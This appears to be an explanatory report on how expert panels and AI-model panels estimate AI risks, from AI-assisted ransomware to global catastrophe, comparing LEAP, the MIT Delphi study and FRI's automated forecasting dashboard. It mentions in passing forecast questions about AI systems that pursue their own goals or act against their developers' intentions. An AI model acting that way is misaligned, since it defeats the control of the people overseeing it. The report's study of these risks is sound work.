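In the pilot's scenario, a criminal group sends tailored emails to staff at a large American company, gets into its systems and installs malicious software, which it uses to steal data or money or to demand a ransom. At their two-hour workshop, Murray and colleagues asked only about the malicious software, starting from the 25% baseline. They described each hypothetical AI model by the hardest exercise it could solve on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. Cybench roughly measures an exercise's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. The five exercises in the workshop ranged in difficulty from finding hidden text in a malicious script, which took 7 minutes, to getting past a website's firewall to run commands on its server, which took five and a half hours.

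The experts put the group's chance of success at 30% to 35% with the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve nearly all of the exercises in Cybench. The exceptions are four exercises that had taken human teams longer than the hardest one the experts saw.

Seven experts answered every question, but the organisers dropped the two who had misread the task. The published table of individual answers omits them, so readers can't calculate how much removing them changed the averages. Two other people left halfway through, and their answers count only for the two easiest exercises. The estimates for the most capable model therefore come from five people.

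The organisers divided the experts into two discussion groups, and the groups reached very different conclusions. The table shows each group's average final estimate, calculated from the individual answers.

| Fastest human time on the hardest exercise the AI could solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
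| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that could solve the harder exercises would help them a lot. Group B thought the exercises were isolated puzzles, whereas a real attacker has to handle many connected problems at once and may not know how to get good work out of a model. For the hardest exercise, the three people in group A gave 70%, 70% and 75%, and the two in group B both gave 38%. The average is 58%, but no individual estimate was within ten points of it.

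Discussion probably widened the gap between the groups. In group A, one person moved from 40% to 55% on the second-hardest exercise after seeing that the others had given 55% and 60%. In group B, one person wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to focus more on whether an exercise resembled a real network and less on its difficulty. People who have settled on a shared argument tend to make the same errors, so five answers from two conversations may be only slightly more informative than two independent answers. Murray and colleagues suggest treating group B's figures as a conservative lower bound, but two people can agree after talking and still both give estimates that are too high.

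The discussions cleared up some confusion. One expert first gave 75% for the easiest exercise, far above everyone else, and cut this to 30% after seeing the other answers. But the experts also asked about details the scenario left open, such as how well the company defended itself, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve an exercise every time or only once. Some felt inclined to raise their estimate with each question because the exercises came in order of difficulty.

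### Turning four numbers into a distribution

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) addressed several of these problems. Nine experts made their estimates in their own time, before and after an online workshop run by superforecasters. An AI counted as solving an exercise only if it succeeded more than nine times in ten. In the study's more detailed scenario, a criminal group of about ten people with roughly $1 million breaks into firms of 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a public web application. The group copies and encrypts the firms' data and demands a ransom of about $100,000.

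The researchers asked about ten factors: the number of such groups, the attempts each group makes in a year, the chance of success at six steps of the attack, the ransom and the victim's recovery costs. To save time, they didn't ask about steps that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time. The expected yearly damage is

*N* × *A* × ∏*pᵢ* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of groups, *A* is the number of attempts per group, *pᵢ* is the chance of completing step *i* after succeeding at the step before, and *D* is the damage from a successful attack. For example, 200 groups that each make 10 attempts, with a 5% chance of overall success and $500,000 of damage each time, would cause $50 million of damage a year. If AI raised each of these four numbers by half, the total would be about five times as high, at $253 million.

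For each factor, the experts considered five levels of AI ability on either Cybench or BountyBench, a test that uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. At each level they answered the IDEA protocol's four questions, giving a lowest value, a highest value, a best estimate and their confidence in the range. Experts can choose the width of the range, as long as their confidence matches it. A range of 25% to 60% from someone who is 80% confident reflects more doubt than the same range from someone who is 95% confident.

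The researchers then fitted a curve to each set of four numbers. For a probability they used a beta distribution, a flexible curve that lies entirely between 0 and 1. Its height at any probability *p* is proportional to

*p*^(α − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(β − 1),

and a computer looks for the values of α and β that best match the expert's answers. Suppose an expert's best guess is 40%, with a range of 25% to 60% and 80% confidence. If α is 5 and β is 7, the curve peaks at exactly 40% and has about 79% of its area between 25% and 60%, which is a close match. The mean of the curve is α/(α + β), or about 42%. This is slightly higher than the best guess because the expert's range extends further above 40% than below it.

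A beta distribution of this kind only covers values between 0 and 1, so it can't describe the number of criminal groups. For quantities, the researchers used a PERT distribution, which is a beta curve stretched between a minimum *a* and a maximum *b*. If its peak is at *m*, its mean is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6. A curve that runs from 100 to 1,000 groups and peaks at 250 has a mean of 350. Experts tend to give the most likely value as their best guess, so multiplying their best guesses would understate the expected damage whenever the curves stretch further above their peaks than below them.

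These curves describe an expert's uncertainty about the average attack and leave out the variation between attacks. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues warn that the approach probably understates total risk when a few enormous losses account for much of the damage. This problem is more serious when estimating the risk of catastrophes than when estimating the risk of ordinary ransomware.

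### Combining the experts by simulation

The researchers combined the nine experts' estimates with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. In each repetition, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves and multiplies the values to get a yearly total. The spread of the totals reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement among them.

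Drawing all the values from one expert keeps that expert's related estimates together. Suppose one expert expects 200 attempts a year with a 10% success rate, and another expects 400 attempts with a 30% success rate. Their forecasts are 20 and 120 successful attacks, an average of 70. If the computer also combined each expert's number of attempts with the other's success rate, it would add results of 60 and 40, and the average of all four would fall to 60. The average would fall because mixing the estimates loses the link between them, which is that the expert who expects more attempts also expects a higher success rate.

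Because the result is a mean, the most worried experts strongly influence it. The distribution of total damage was so skewed that its mean lay above the 75th percentile. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions. Human experts estimated only one of the study's nine scenarios, and AI models playing the part of experts estimated the other eight.

### What the experts disagreed about

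The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage they would do, than about probabilities. As the assumed AI became more capable, their disagreement about quantities grew, but their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. The difference is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. If criminals already complete a step 60% of the time, AI can raise their success rate by at most two-thirds, but an expert can predict that AI will increase the number of criminals tenfold.

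Another possible reason, based on the workshop discussion, is that the quantities depend heavily on how criminals and victims behave. Some experts doubted that lack of technical skill was what kept people out of ransomware. LockBit, a gang that lets affiliates use its software, asked newcomers for a one-bitcoin deposit, and victims take threats more seriously from a gang with a reputation. Other experts expected newcomers to work alone with old ransomware code that anyone can download. The experts also thought AI could automate much of the slow technical work, but some questioned whether gangs would want the attention that more attacks would bring.

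The experts had similar arguments about ransoms. Gangs already tend to ask for what a victim can afford, which would limit how much AI could add. But AI might help them find crueller forms of extortion, such as threatening to harm hospital patients. A hacking test provides little evidence on any of these points, or on whether a model that is good at coding would be good at negotiating a ransom. That last probability was among those the experts disagreed about most.

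The researchers also tested whether the experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. An expert whose answer is far from those of eight well-informed colleagues has some reason to doubt it. For each expert, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the width of the expert's ranges and the distance of the expert's best guesses from the group's average. A correlation of 1 would mean that the expert's ranges were always wider for more unusual answers, and a correlation near 0 would mean there was no relationship. The average was 0.38, with a range of 0.08 to 0.8 across experts.

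A low correlation doesn't prove that an expert is overconfident, because the expert may know something that the others don't, or the whole group may be wrong. The measure also ignores the stated confidence level, so it treats a range given with 60% confidence like one given with 95%. Even so, such large differences between experts are a reason not to give more weight to those who sound most certain.

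Some answers were strange. One expert put a factor at a third of its baseline value, even though the question was about how much AI would help attackers. Murray and colleagues suspect this expert overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same figure for all five levels of AI ability, which could reflect carelessness or a reasonable belief that better hacking skills would make no difference to that factor. With only nine experts, one mistaken estimate can noticeably change the average.

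The experts' estimates rose more steeply with BountyBench results than with Cybench results. They may have found real software flaws more convincing than exercises, as group B in the pilot would have. The five BountyBench tasks may also have covered a wider range of difficulty, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Ten small questions or one large one

Multiplying estimates of many separate factors may give a worse answer than asking experts directly how much damage they expect. An expert asked directly can consider anything that seems important, while the formula includes only what its designers thought of. SaferAI's model assumes that defences stay the same, although companies that lose more money to attacks will probably spend more on preventing them. It also ignores any link between the success rate and the number of attackers, although more criminals may take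 up a crime that has become easier. If experts agree on every factor but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the factors fit together, and a single formula hides that disagreement.

Small errors can also compound, because the formula multiplies nine terms: the number of groups, the attempts per group, six probabilities and the damage. If each term is too high by a factor of 1.2, the result is 1.2⁹, or about 5.2, times what it should be. If each is equally likely to be too high or too low by that factor, and the errors are independent, they partly cancel and the result is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.7. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a review of research on splitting up estimates, warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors. An expert who overrates AI is likely to do so on most questions, which would make the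 errors correlated.

Murray and colleagues argue for the small questions in their methodology paper because a broad question forces experts to juggle several factors at once, which makes their answers less accurate. Small questions are also easier to match to particular tests, and the answers show which steps of an attack AI helps with most, so defenders know where to spend money. Reviewers can also check the answers one by one. In one trial, the researchers falsified three of twelve baseline probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, and asked a cybersecurity expert to review all twelve. The expert objected to all three false ones. The trial had only one reviewer, but nobody could have checked a single overall estimate of yearly damage in this way.

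A direct question can also hide disagreement, because each expert may imagine a different kind of attack. In the pilot, experts made different assumptions even about a single step. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that splitting the question further doesn't always solve this, because experts may picture different methods for each small step, and the combined estimate may then describe an attack that could never happen. They therefore stop dividing a step when choosing its parts would introduce more error than having the expert judge it as a whole.

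Experiments on other subjects give some support to splitting a large estimate into smaller ones. MacGregor's *Judgmental Decomposition* reanalysed two earlier studies and found that multiplying smaller estimates improved accuracy on nine problems with extreme and uncertain answers, but not on six others. One of the problems was to estimate how many packs of Polaroid film were used in the United States in 1970. The yearly damage from ransomware is also large and uncertain, so splitting it up might help, although the film problem did not involve attackers and defenders reacting to each other.

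*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on predicting other people's decisions, which is closer to the problem of cybercrime. In April 2019, the researchers asked 96 people for three forecasts, including whether Theresa May, then the British prime minister, would call an election within 30 days. The participants first answered directly, then estimated her chance of winning and the lowest chance of winning at which she would call an election. The researchers combined these two estimates with four formulas and compared the results with the direct forecasts.

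Three of the formulas beat the direct forecasts. The fourth did worse because it treated a win as certain if its estimated chance was above the threshold, and as impossible if it was below. The other formulas may have done well partly because their forecasts were cautious. One of them can only produce forecasts between about 27% and 73%, which helps people who are often confidently wrong but would be useless for estimating the chance of a rare disaster. The formulas also tended to make the best forecasters' predictions less accurate.

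About three in ten participants changed their direct forecast after working through the smaller questions, and their Brier scores improved by an average of 0.05. This suggests a panel could answer the smaller questions first and then estimate the total directly, so that experts could correct for anything the formula left out. SaferAI hopes to collect both kinds of estimate, as the worm survey did, but has not yet compared them on its ransomware scenario.

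## Two large expert panels of 2026 and what each counted as a catastrophe

In 2026, two panels of more than 250 experts each published estimates of the risk of a catastrophe from AI. The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which FRI runs, gave a 0.3% chance by 2030. A Delphi study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported a 21.5% chance over nearly the same period, from one of 24 categories of risk. The second figure is about 70 times the first, but the panels were estimating very different events. LEAP counted only disasters that kill more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, while the Delphi study also counted a financial loss of $100 billion.

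### A panel that answers every month

FRI started LEAP in June 2025 and plans to run it until 2028. More than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer a new set of questions, called a wave, roughly once a month. FRI weights the public's answers to match the US population. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report on the first three waves, describes the panel's aim as mapping what each group believes about AI and why.

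The experts in the first waves included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. More than half of the computer scientists and about four in five of the economists were professors. Twenty of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. This group is closer to what most people mean by a panel of AI experts than the experts in the 2022 tournament, many of whom had links to effective altruism.

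The professions gave similar forecasts. Of 408 pairwise comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. Individuals disagreed much more. A quarter of the experts forecast that drugs discovered by AI would account for 50% or more of new US drug sales in 2040, and another quarter forecast 10% or less.

A one-off survey can't show whether its results differ from an earlier survey's because opinions changed or because different people replied. LEAP questions the same people repeatedly, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests may help separate real changes of mind from noise. The benefit also depends on repeating the questions. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* says LEAP did not repeat a first-wave question until Wave 8, when it asked again about AI's effect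 on society by 2040.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

LEAP's first wave described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer.

No official statistic will show which scenario fits best, so FRI asked members to predict what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each one in December 2030. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one.

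FRI's November 2025 report presented these answers as probabilities, so experts appeared to give rapid progress a 23% chance. Readers objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario answers 30%, however confident they are in that share. Similarly, predicting that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

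FRI corrected the report, including the words "closest match", and it now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will call the rapid scenario the closest match. Panellists will have to choose one of three descriptions, so some could choose the rapid scenario even if AI has not done everything in it.

The two quantities are the same only if every panellist would recognise rapid progress when it happened and nobody would see it when it had not. If *r* is the probability of rapid progress, the expected share of votes for it is

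*r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*,

where *a* is the share who would vote for the rapid scenario if progress had been rapid, and *b* is the share who would do so if it had not. With *a* at 80% and *b* at 10%, an expected share of 23% implies that *r* is about 19%. With *a* at 60% and *b* at 20%, it implies only 7.5%. FRI didn't ask for *a* or *b*, so nobody can recover the experts' probability of rapid progress from their answers.

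### The catastrophe forecasts in Wave 9

In LEAP's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, experts estimated how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) defined as it had in 2022. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' unconditional medians as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The 2050 figure falls between the 2022 tournament's medians of 0.73% for superforecasters and 5% for AI experts.

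The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the experts' median risk estimates for slow and rapid AI progress. If progress is slow, the medians are 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, so that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks, the medians are 1%, 5% and 10%. FRI describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is correct for 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 estimate rises more than twelvefold.

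In their written explanations, both optimists and pessimists said faster progress is more dangerous because governments and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into acting.

Weighting the rapid scenario's forecasts by the 23% from the first wave and the slow scenario's by 77% gives 0.29% by 2030 and 1.9% by 2050, almost exactly the unconditional medians. The match may be a coincidence, because the calculation treats a share of votes as a probability. It also gives the moderate scenario, which the average expert expected to get about half the votes, the same risk as the slow one.

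Experts may also have given rapid progress too little weight. Todd (2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most and that AI experts had underestimated it less. But even someone certain of rapid progress would only raise LEAP's probability of a catastrophe by 2050 from 2% to 5% if they accepted the experts' conditional medians. Someone who thinks the risk is far higher must disagree with the panel about what advanced AI would do, as well as when it will arrive.

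Wave 9 also asked about a catastrophe of the same size from any cause. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave this a 15% chance by 2100, compared with 10% for one caused by AI. FRI calculated AI's share of the total for each person, and the median was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming part of every route to catastrophe, including war and disease. If they are right, whether a catastrophe counts as an AI catastrophe is partly a matter of definition. Others thought the dangers without AI were substantial.

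### Fifty deaths or $100 billion

The same wave also covered a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Fewer named transport accidents or people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

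Experts and superforecasters also agreed about timing. Assuming the event happens by 2050, both groups gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these by each group's overall probability of the event by 2050 gives about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035 for experts, and about 18% and 35% for superforecasters. These results are approximate because they combine medians from different questions.

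In 2022 superforecasters had been far less worried than experts, but here they were slightly more worried. The old disagreement may remain, because it was about disasters on the scale of hundreds of millions of deaths, and one serious accident could kill 50 people. FRI's summary of Wave 9 gives only the experts' medians for a global catastrophe, so the agreement it reports is about the smaller event. Readers have some reason to check such summaries against the full reports. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment complains that FRI's summary of Wave 5 and the full report gave very different impressions of when AI would overtake human forecasters. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it is not a neutral critic.

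Both groups also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. FRI did not count this because the question required a restriction on the initial release, and Anthropic had already released both models.

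### The Delphi study led from MIT

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries. The researchers, from MIT and the University of Queensland, asked which risks deserve attention first and who should deal with them. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Nearly half of those who named an employer worked at universities, and nine people worked at frontier AI companies. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others nominated themselves through an open form.

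The study divided AI risk into 24 areas, from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the areas they said they knew, so the number of ratings varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each area they rated, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. One expert, for example, gave discrimination by AI a 70% chance of substantial harm and a 30% chance of severe harm over five years.

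The experts answered in September 2025 and could revise their answers in October and November, after seeing anonymous comments and charts of the group's ratings. In all, 214 people (79%) completed the three rounds. They gave separate answers for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments continue their existing practices but add no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they also make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm by late 2030 in four areas.

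| Risk area | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The study's best-known finding, that 18 of the 24 areas carry at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, assumes business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, the number above 10% falls to five: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. All 24 areas remain at 5% or more. A University of Queensland press release (2026) describes the first finding as what experts expect "if no action is taken", which is too strong, because business as usual includes everything companies and governments were already doing. Saeri and colleagues didn't list any policies for the pragmatic-mitigations scenario, so experts may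 have imagined quite different ones.

The 10% line is arbitrary, as the researchers acknowledge, and small changes to the definitions or sampling error could move an area across it. The average for false information was 12.8%, but its 95% confidence interval, from 8.9% to 18.1%, includes 10%.

Readers also can't add up the estimates for each area to find the total risk, because the areas overlap and are not independent. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and competition between developers is a cause of other harms on the list. If 18 independent areas each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. If one underlying disaster accounted for all the estimates, the total would be no higher than the largest of them, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the total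 and warn against inferring a high one.

### What the Delphi study counted as catastrophic

An event counts as a catastrophe if it reaches the top level of the study's scale for any of ten kinds of harm. More than a million deaths would qualify, and so would more than $100 billion in financial losses, even with no deaths. A computer worm that caused $150 billion in losses, the top of the range Halstead and Righetti considered, would therefore qualify. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's website, also mentions the collapse of democratic norms or privacy.

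These outcomes are not equally bad. Saeri and colleagues concede that a permanent authoritarian takeover of the world might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after survey testers pointed out that some harms already cost more than that each year. The next level down still ended at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level.

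The scale doesn't make clear whether the $100 billion must come from one event or can build up over five years. At least one expert seems to have added up the losses, writing that modest measures against discrimination would struggle to keep its cost below $20 billion a year, which comes to $100 billion over five years. If losses can be added up this way, ordinary crime could count as a catastrophe. LEAP's median expert expects cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028 even if AI progresses slowly. At that rate the total would pass $100 billion within four years, although AI would be responsible for only part of it.

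Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) gave a one-in-five chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do harm "that could kill millions". That figure matches the study's estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks. But an expert could have given either estimate while expecting a very expensive cyberattack that killed few people.

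### How much of the gap comes from definitions

The table sets the two panels side by side. LEAP's figures are medians and the Delphi study's are means.

| Panel and event | Threshold | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, global catastrophe caused by AI | More than 10% of people die within five years | By 2030 / 2050 | None | 0.3% / 2% |
| | | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Slow progress | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
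| | | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Rapid progress | 1% / 5% / 10% |
| LEAP, smaller event caused by AI | 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | By 2050 | None | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70% |
| Delphi experts, harm from dangerous capabilities | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion of loss, or comparable intangible harm | Late 2025 to late 2030 | Business as usual | 21.5% |
| | | | Pragmatic mitigations | 12% |

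Using a lower threshold within LEAP raises the estimate nearly as much as moving from LEAP to the Delphi study. The medians of LEAP's experts imply about a 16% chance of the smaller event by 2031, roughly 50 times the 0.3% they gave a global catastrophe by 2030. The Delphi study's 21.5% is about 70 times that 0.3%.

This doesn't prove that the threshold explains nearly all of the gap. Any single event that kills a million people or costs more than $100 billion also meets LEAP's lower threshold, but many events that meet LEAP's would fall far short of the Delphi study's. LEAP's experts should therefore put the chance of deaths or financial losses on the Delphi study's scale below 16%, and perhaps far below. But the Delphi study also counted intangible harm, and possibly losses that accumulate over several years, which LEAP's question left out.

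The time horizon also has a large effect. LEAP's 2% by 2050 is almost seven times its 0.3% by 2030, but both work out at between 0.07% and 0.08% a year, so the 2050 figure is higher mainly because the period is longer. The Delphi study's 21.5% over five years is equivalent to about 4.7% a year. If that rate continued for 25 years, the total would be about 70%, the same as superforecasters gave LEAP's smaller event by 2050. The 21.5% and 70% estimates may therefore be consistent, although they would appear to disagree if reported without their dates.

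The choice of average probably widens the gap further. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, so the means may lie well above the medians. Readers can calculate the medians from the published data. The Delphi figure is also higher because it assumes business as usual, whereas LEAP's unconditional forecasts allow for whatever new safety measures the experts expect. In the Delphi study, pragmatic mitigations cut the estimate for dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to 12%.

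Some of the gap may be a real difference in how worried the two panels are. Every Delphi participant had worked or published on AI risk, while LEAP's experts include many economists and computer scientists who study other aspects of AI. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge self-selection, and add that experts may be most concerned about their own specialities. Their design increased the effect of that tendency, because only people who claimed to know about weapons and cyberattacks estimated the harm from them. In contrast, LEAP asked experts from every field on its panel about a global catastrophe.

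## Panels made up of AI models

A panel can be made up of AI models instead of people, either several different models or several copies of one model, each told to answer as a different expert. Such panels are much cheaper and faster than human ones, and a model can answer thousands of questions without fatigue. In September 2026 FRI began publishing an AI panel's forecasts of nearly the same catastrophes it had asked LEAP's experts to forecast three months earlier.

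### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

FRI publishes the AI panel's forecasts on a dashboard called the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which it launched on 11 September 2026. FRI selects the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, taking at most one from each model family. At launch, the panel consisted of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

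The panel answers every week. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The published figure is the unweighted median, which for four models is the average of the middle two answers. The table compares the panel's forecasts from 10 September 2026 with the medians of LEAP's experts on a similar question. In both cases, a catastrophe means the death of about a tenth of humanity or more.

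| Catastrophe | Date | AIRO | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI | Within 12 months | 0.01% | |
| | By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| | By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| | By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| From any cause | Within 12 months | 0.04% | |
| | By 2030 | 1.1% | |
| | By 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| | By 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The AI models and the experts differ mainly about the years after 2030. AIRO's figures imply a risk of about 0.1% a year until 2030 and 0.29% a year from then until 2050. The experts' figures imply about 0.09% a year in the later period, hardly more than in the earlier one.

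The forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median was 6%, so the other two models must both have given between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three of the four were therefore well above the human experts, and one was slightly below. With only four models, replacing one can move the median even if nothing has happened in the world. The Forecasting Research Institute publishes each model's forecast separately, so readers can check for this.

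AIRO also measures how the models' risk forecasts depend on AI progress. Each model forecasts the best score on the Epoch index six months ahead, then forecasts the risk again assuming faster or slower progress than it expected. The median forecast for March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score that it had given a 25% chance of being exceeded, its probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. That would raise the headline figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

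Other questions cover epidemics, cyberattacks and harm from AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. An event can reach a given threshold through deaths, illness or economic damage, and AIRO treats 100,000 deaths as equivalent to $220 billion. A cyberattack that killed nobody but caused $220 billion in damage could therefore reach the same threshold as an epidemic that killed 100,000 people.

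### Simulated experts and human experts

AIRO's panel consists of four different models, whereas Lorenz and Fritz built a Delphi panel from five copies of a single model. They gave each copy a different persona, including a malware analyst, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. The copies go through the usual Delphi rounds, with an AI mediator instead of a human facilitator.

Nobody knows the true chance that criminals will succeed with AI's help, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested their panels on numbers they could check. They took the published scores of AI systems on three hacking tests, hid one score at a time, and asked a panel to estimate it from the other scores and a description of the system. They did this with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. The correlation between the estimates and the true scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

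Some of this success came from patterns in the surrounding numbers. On BountyBench, the correlation was already about 0.82 when the panels had only anonymous scores. Cybench is a better test of the models' knowledge, because the correlation there was near zero or negative without descriptions and above 0.85 with them.

Lorenz and Fritz also report that the panels beat simple rules of thumb, but on Cybench and the third test, CyberGym, the rule was to guess the average of the remaining scores. The higher the hidden score, the lower that average, so the rule's guesses always have a correlation of −1 with the true scores, and any sensible method would beat it. Predicting how an AI system will score on a test is also a different task from predicting what criminals will do with it.

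To compare their AI panels with people, Lorenz and Fritz gave the panels the five questions about malicious software from SaferAI's pilot. The pilot's two discussion groups differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from group A, the more worried group, by 5.0 points, and the Opus 4.1 panel by 12.8.

The GPT-5.1 panel was therefore closer to one human group than the two human groups were to each other. This is easy to achieve, because the human groups were small and disagreed strongly. By the same figures, the panel was at least 11.6 points (16.6 − 5.0) from group B. On one exercise, both AI panels gave higher answers (51% to 61%) than either human group (30% to 39%). Lorenz and Fritz say this may be because the human experts had noticed that the exercise was easier than its solving time suggested.

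The personas had little effect. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced all five with a single superforecaster persona, the estimates changed by an average of 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1. Changing the model moved them by at least 7.8 points (12.8 − 5.0). Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the Delphi procedure matters more than the personas' supposed expertise. But in SaferAI's early experiments, a second round of estimates made no significant difference to their quality. Five personas run on one model may be closer to one panellist than to five.

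SaferAI's larger study used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts, who gave estimates in a single round. For the one ransomware scenario that human experts also estimated, Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, were up to 70% lower than the humans'. These gaps compound because SaferAI's formula multiplies the factors, and the humans' estimate of how much AI would increase the total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

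The human estimates may be wrong, since they came from nine people who disagreed most about these same quantities. The simulated experts varied less, possibly because they were all the same model. They also made mistakes that the humans mostly avoided. For some factors, they predicted that criminals would gain less from an AI that could solve a harder exercise, even though the instructions stated that it could also solve all the easier ones.

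In two of the study's nine scenarios, the simulated experts' answers implied that the AI of the time reduced the risk. Their stated reason was that unreliable tools could mislead attackers or slow them down, but part of the reduction came from how the mean is calculated. Suppose the baseline number of criminal groups runs from 100 to 1,000 and peaks at 250, which gives a mean of 350 under SaferAI's formula. If a simulated expert also gives 250 as the most likely number, but with a narrower range of 150 to 350, the mean is 250. That is 29% lower, although the expert never predicted a fall. Murray and colleagues found such narrow, symmetrical ranges in several scenarios, and they warn that the AI panel may underestimate total risk throughout. One cybersecurity expert reviewed all the panel's estimates for implausible values.

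### Accuracy on questions that resolve

AI forecasters have improved quickly on ordinary forecasting questions. FRI's ForecastBench test compares them with superforecasters on questions about data series, such as share prices, and questions from prediction markets. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system whose accuracy on ForecastBench was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. On 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market, the system was slightly less accurate than the market price, but the average of its forecast and the price was more accurate than the price alone.

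In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported the same result for several more systems, the best of which came from the company Cassi AI. These specialised systems break a question into parts, search for recent information and combine several models' answers. AIRO uses general-purpose models, which are probably some months behind.

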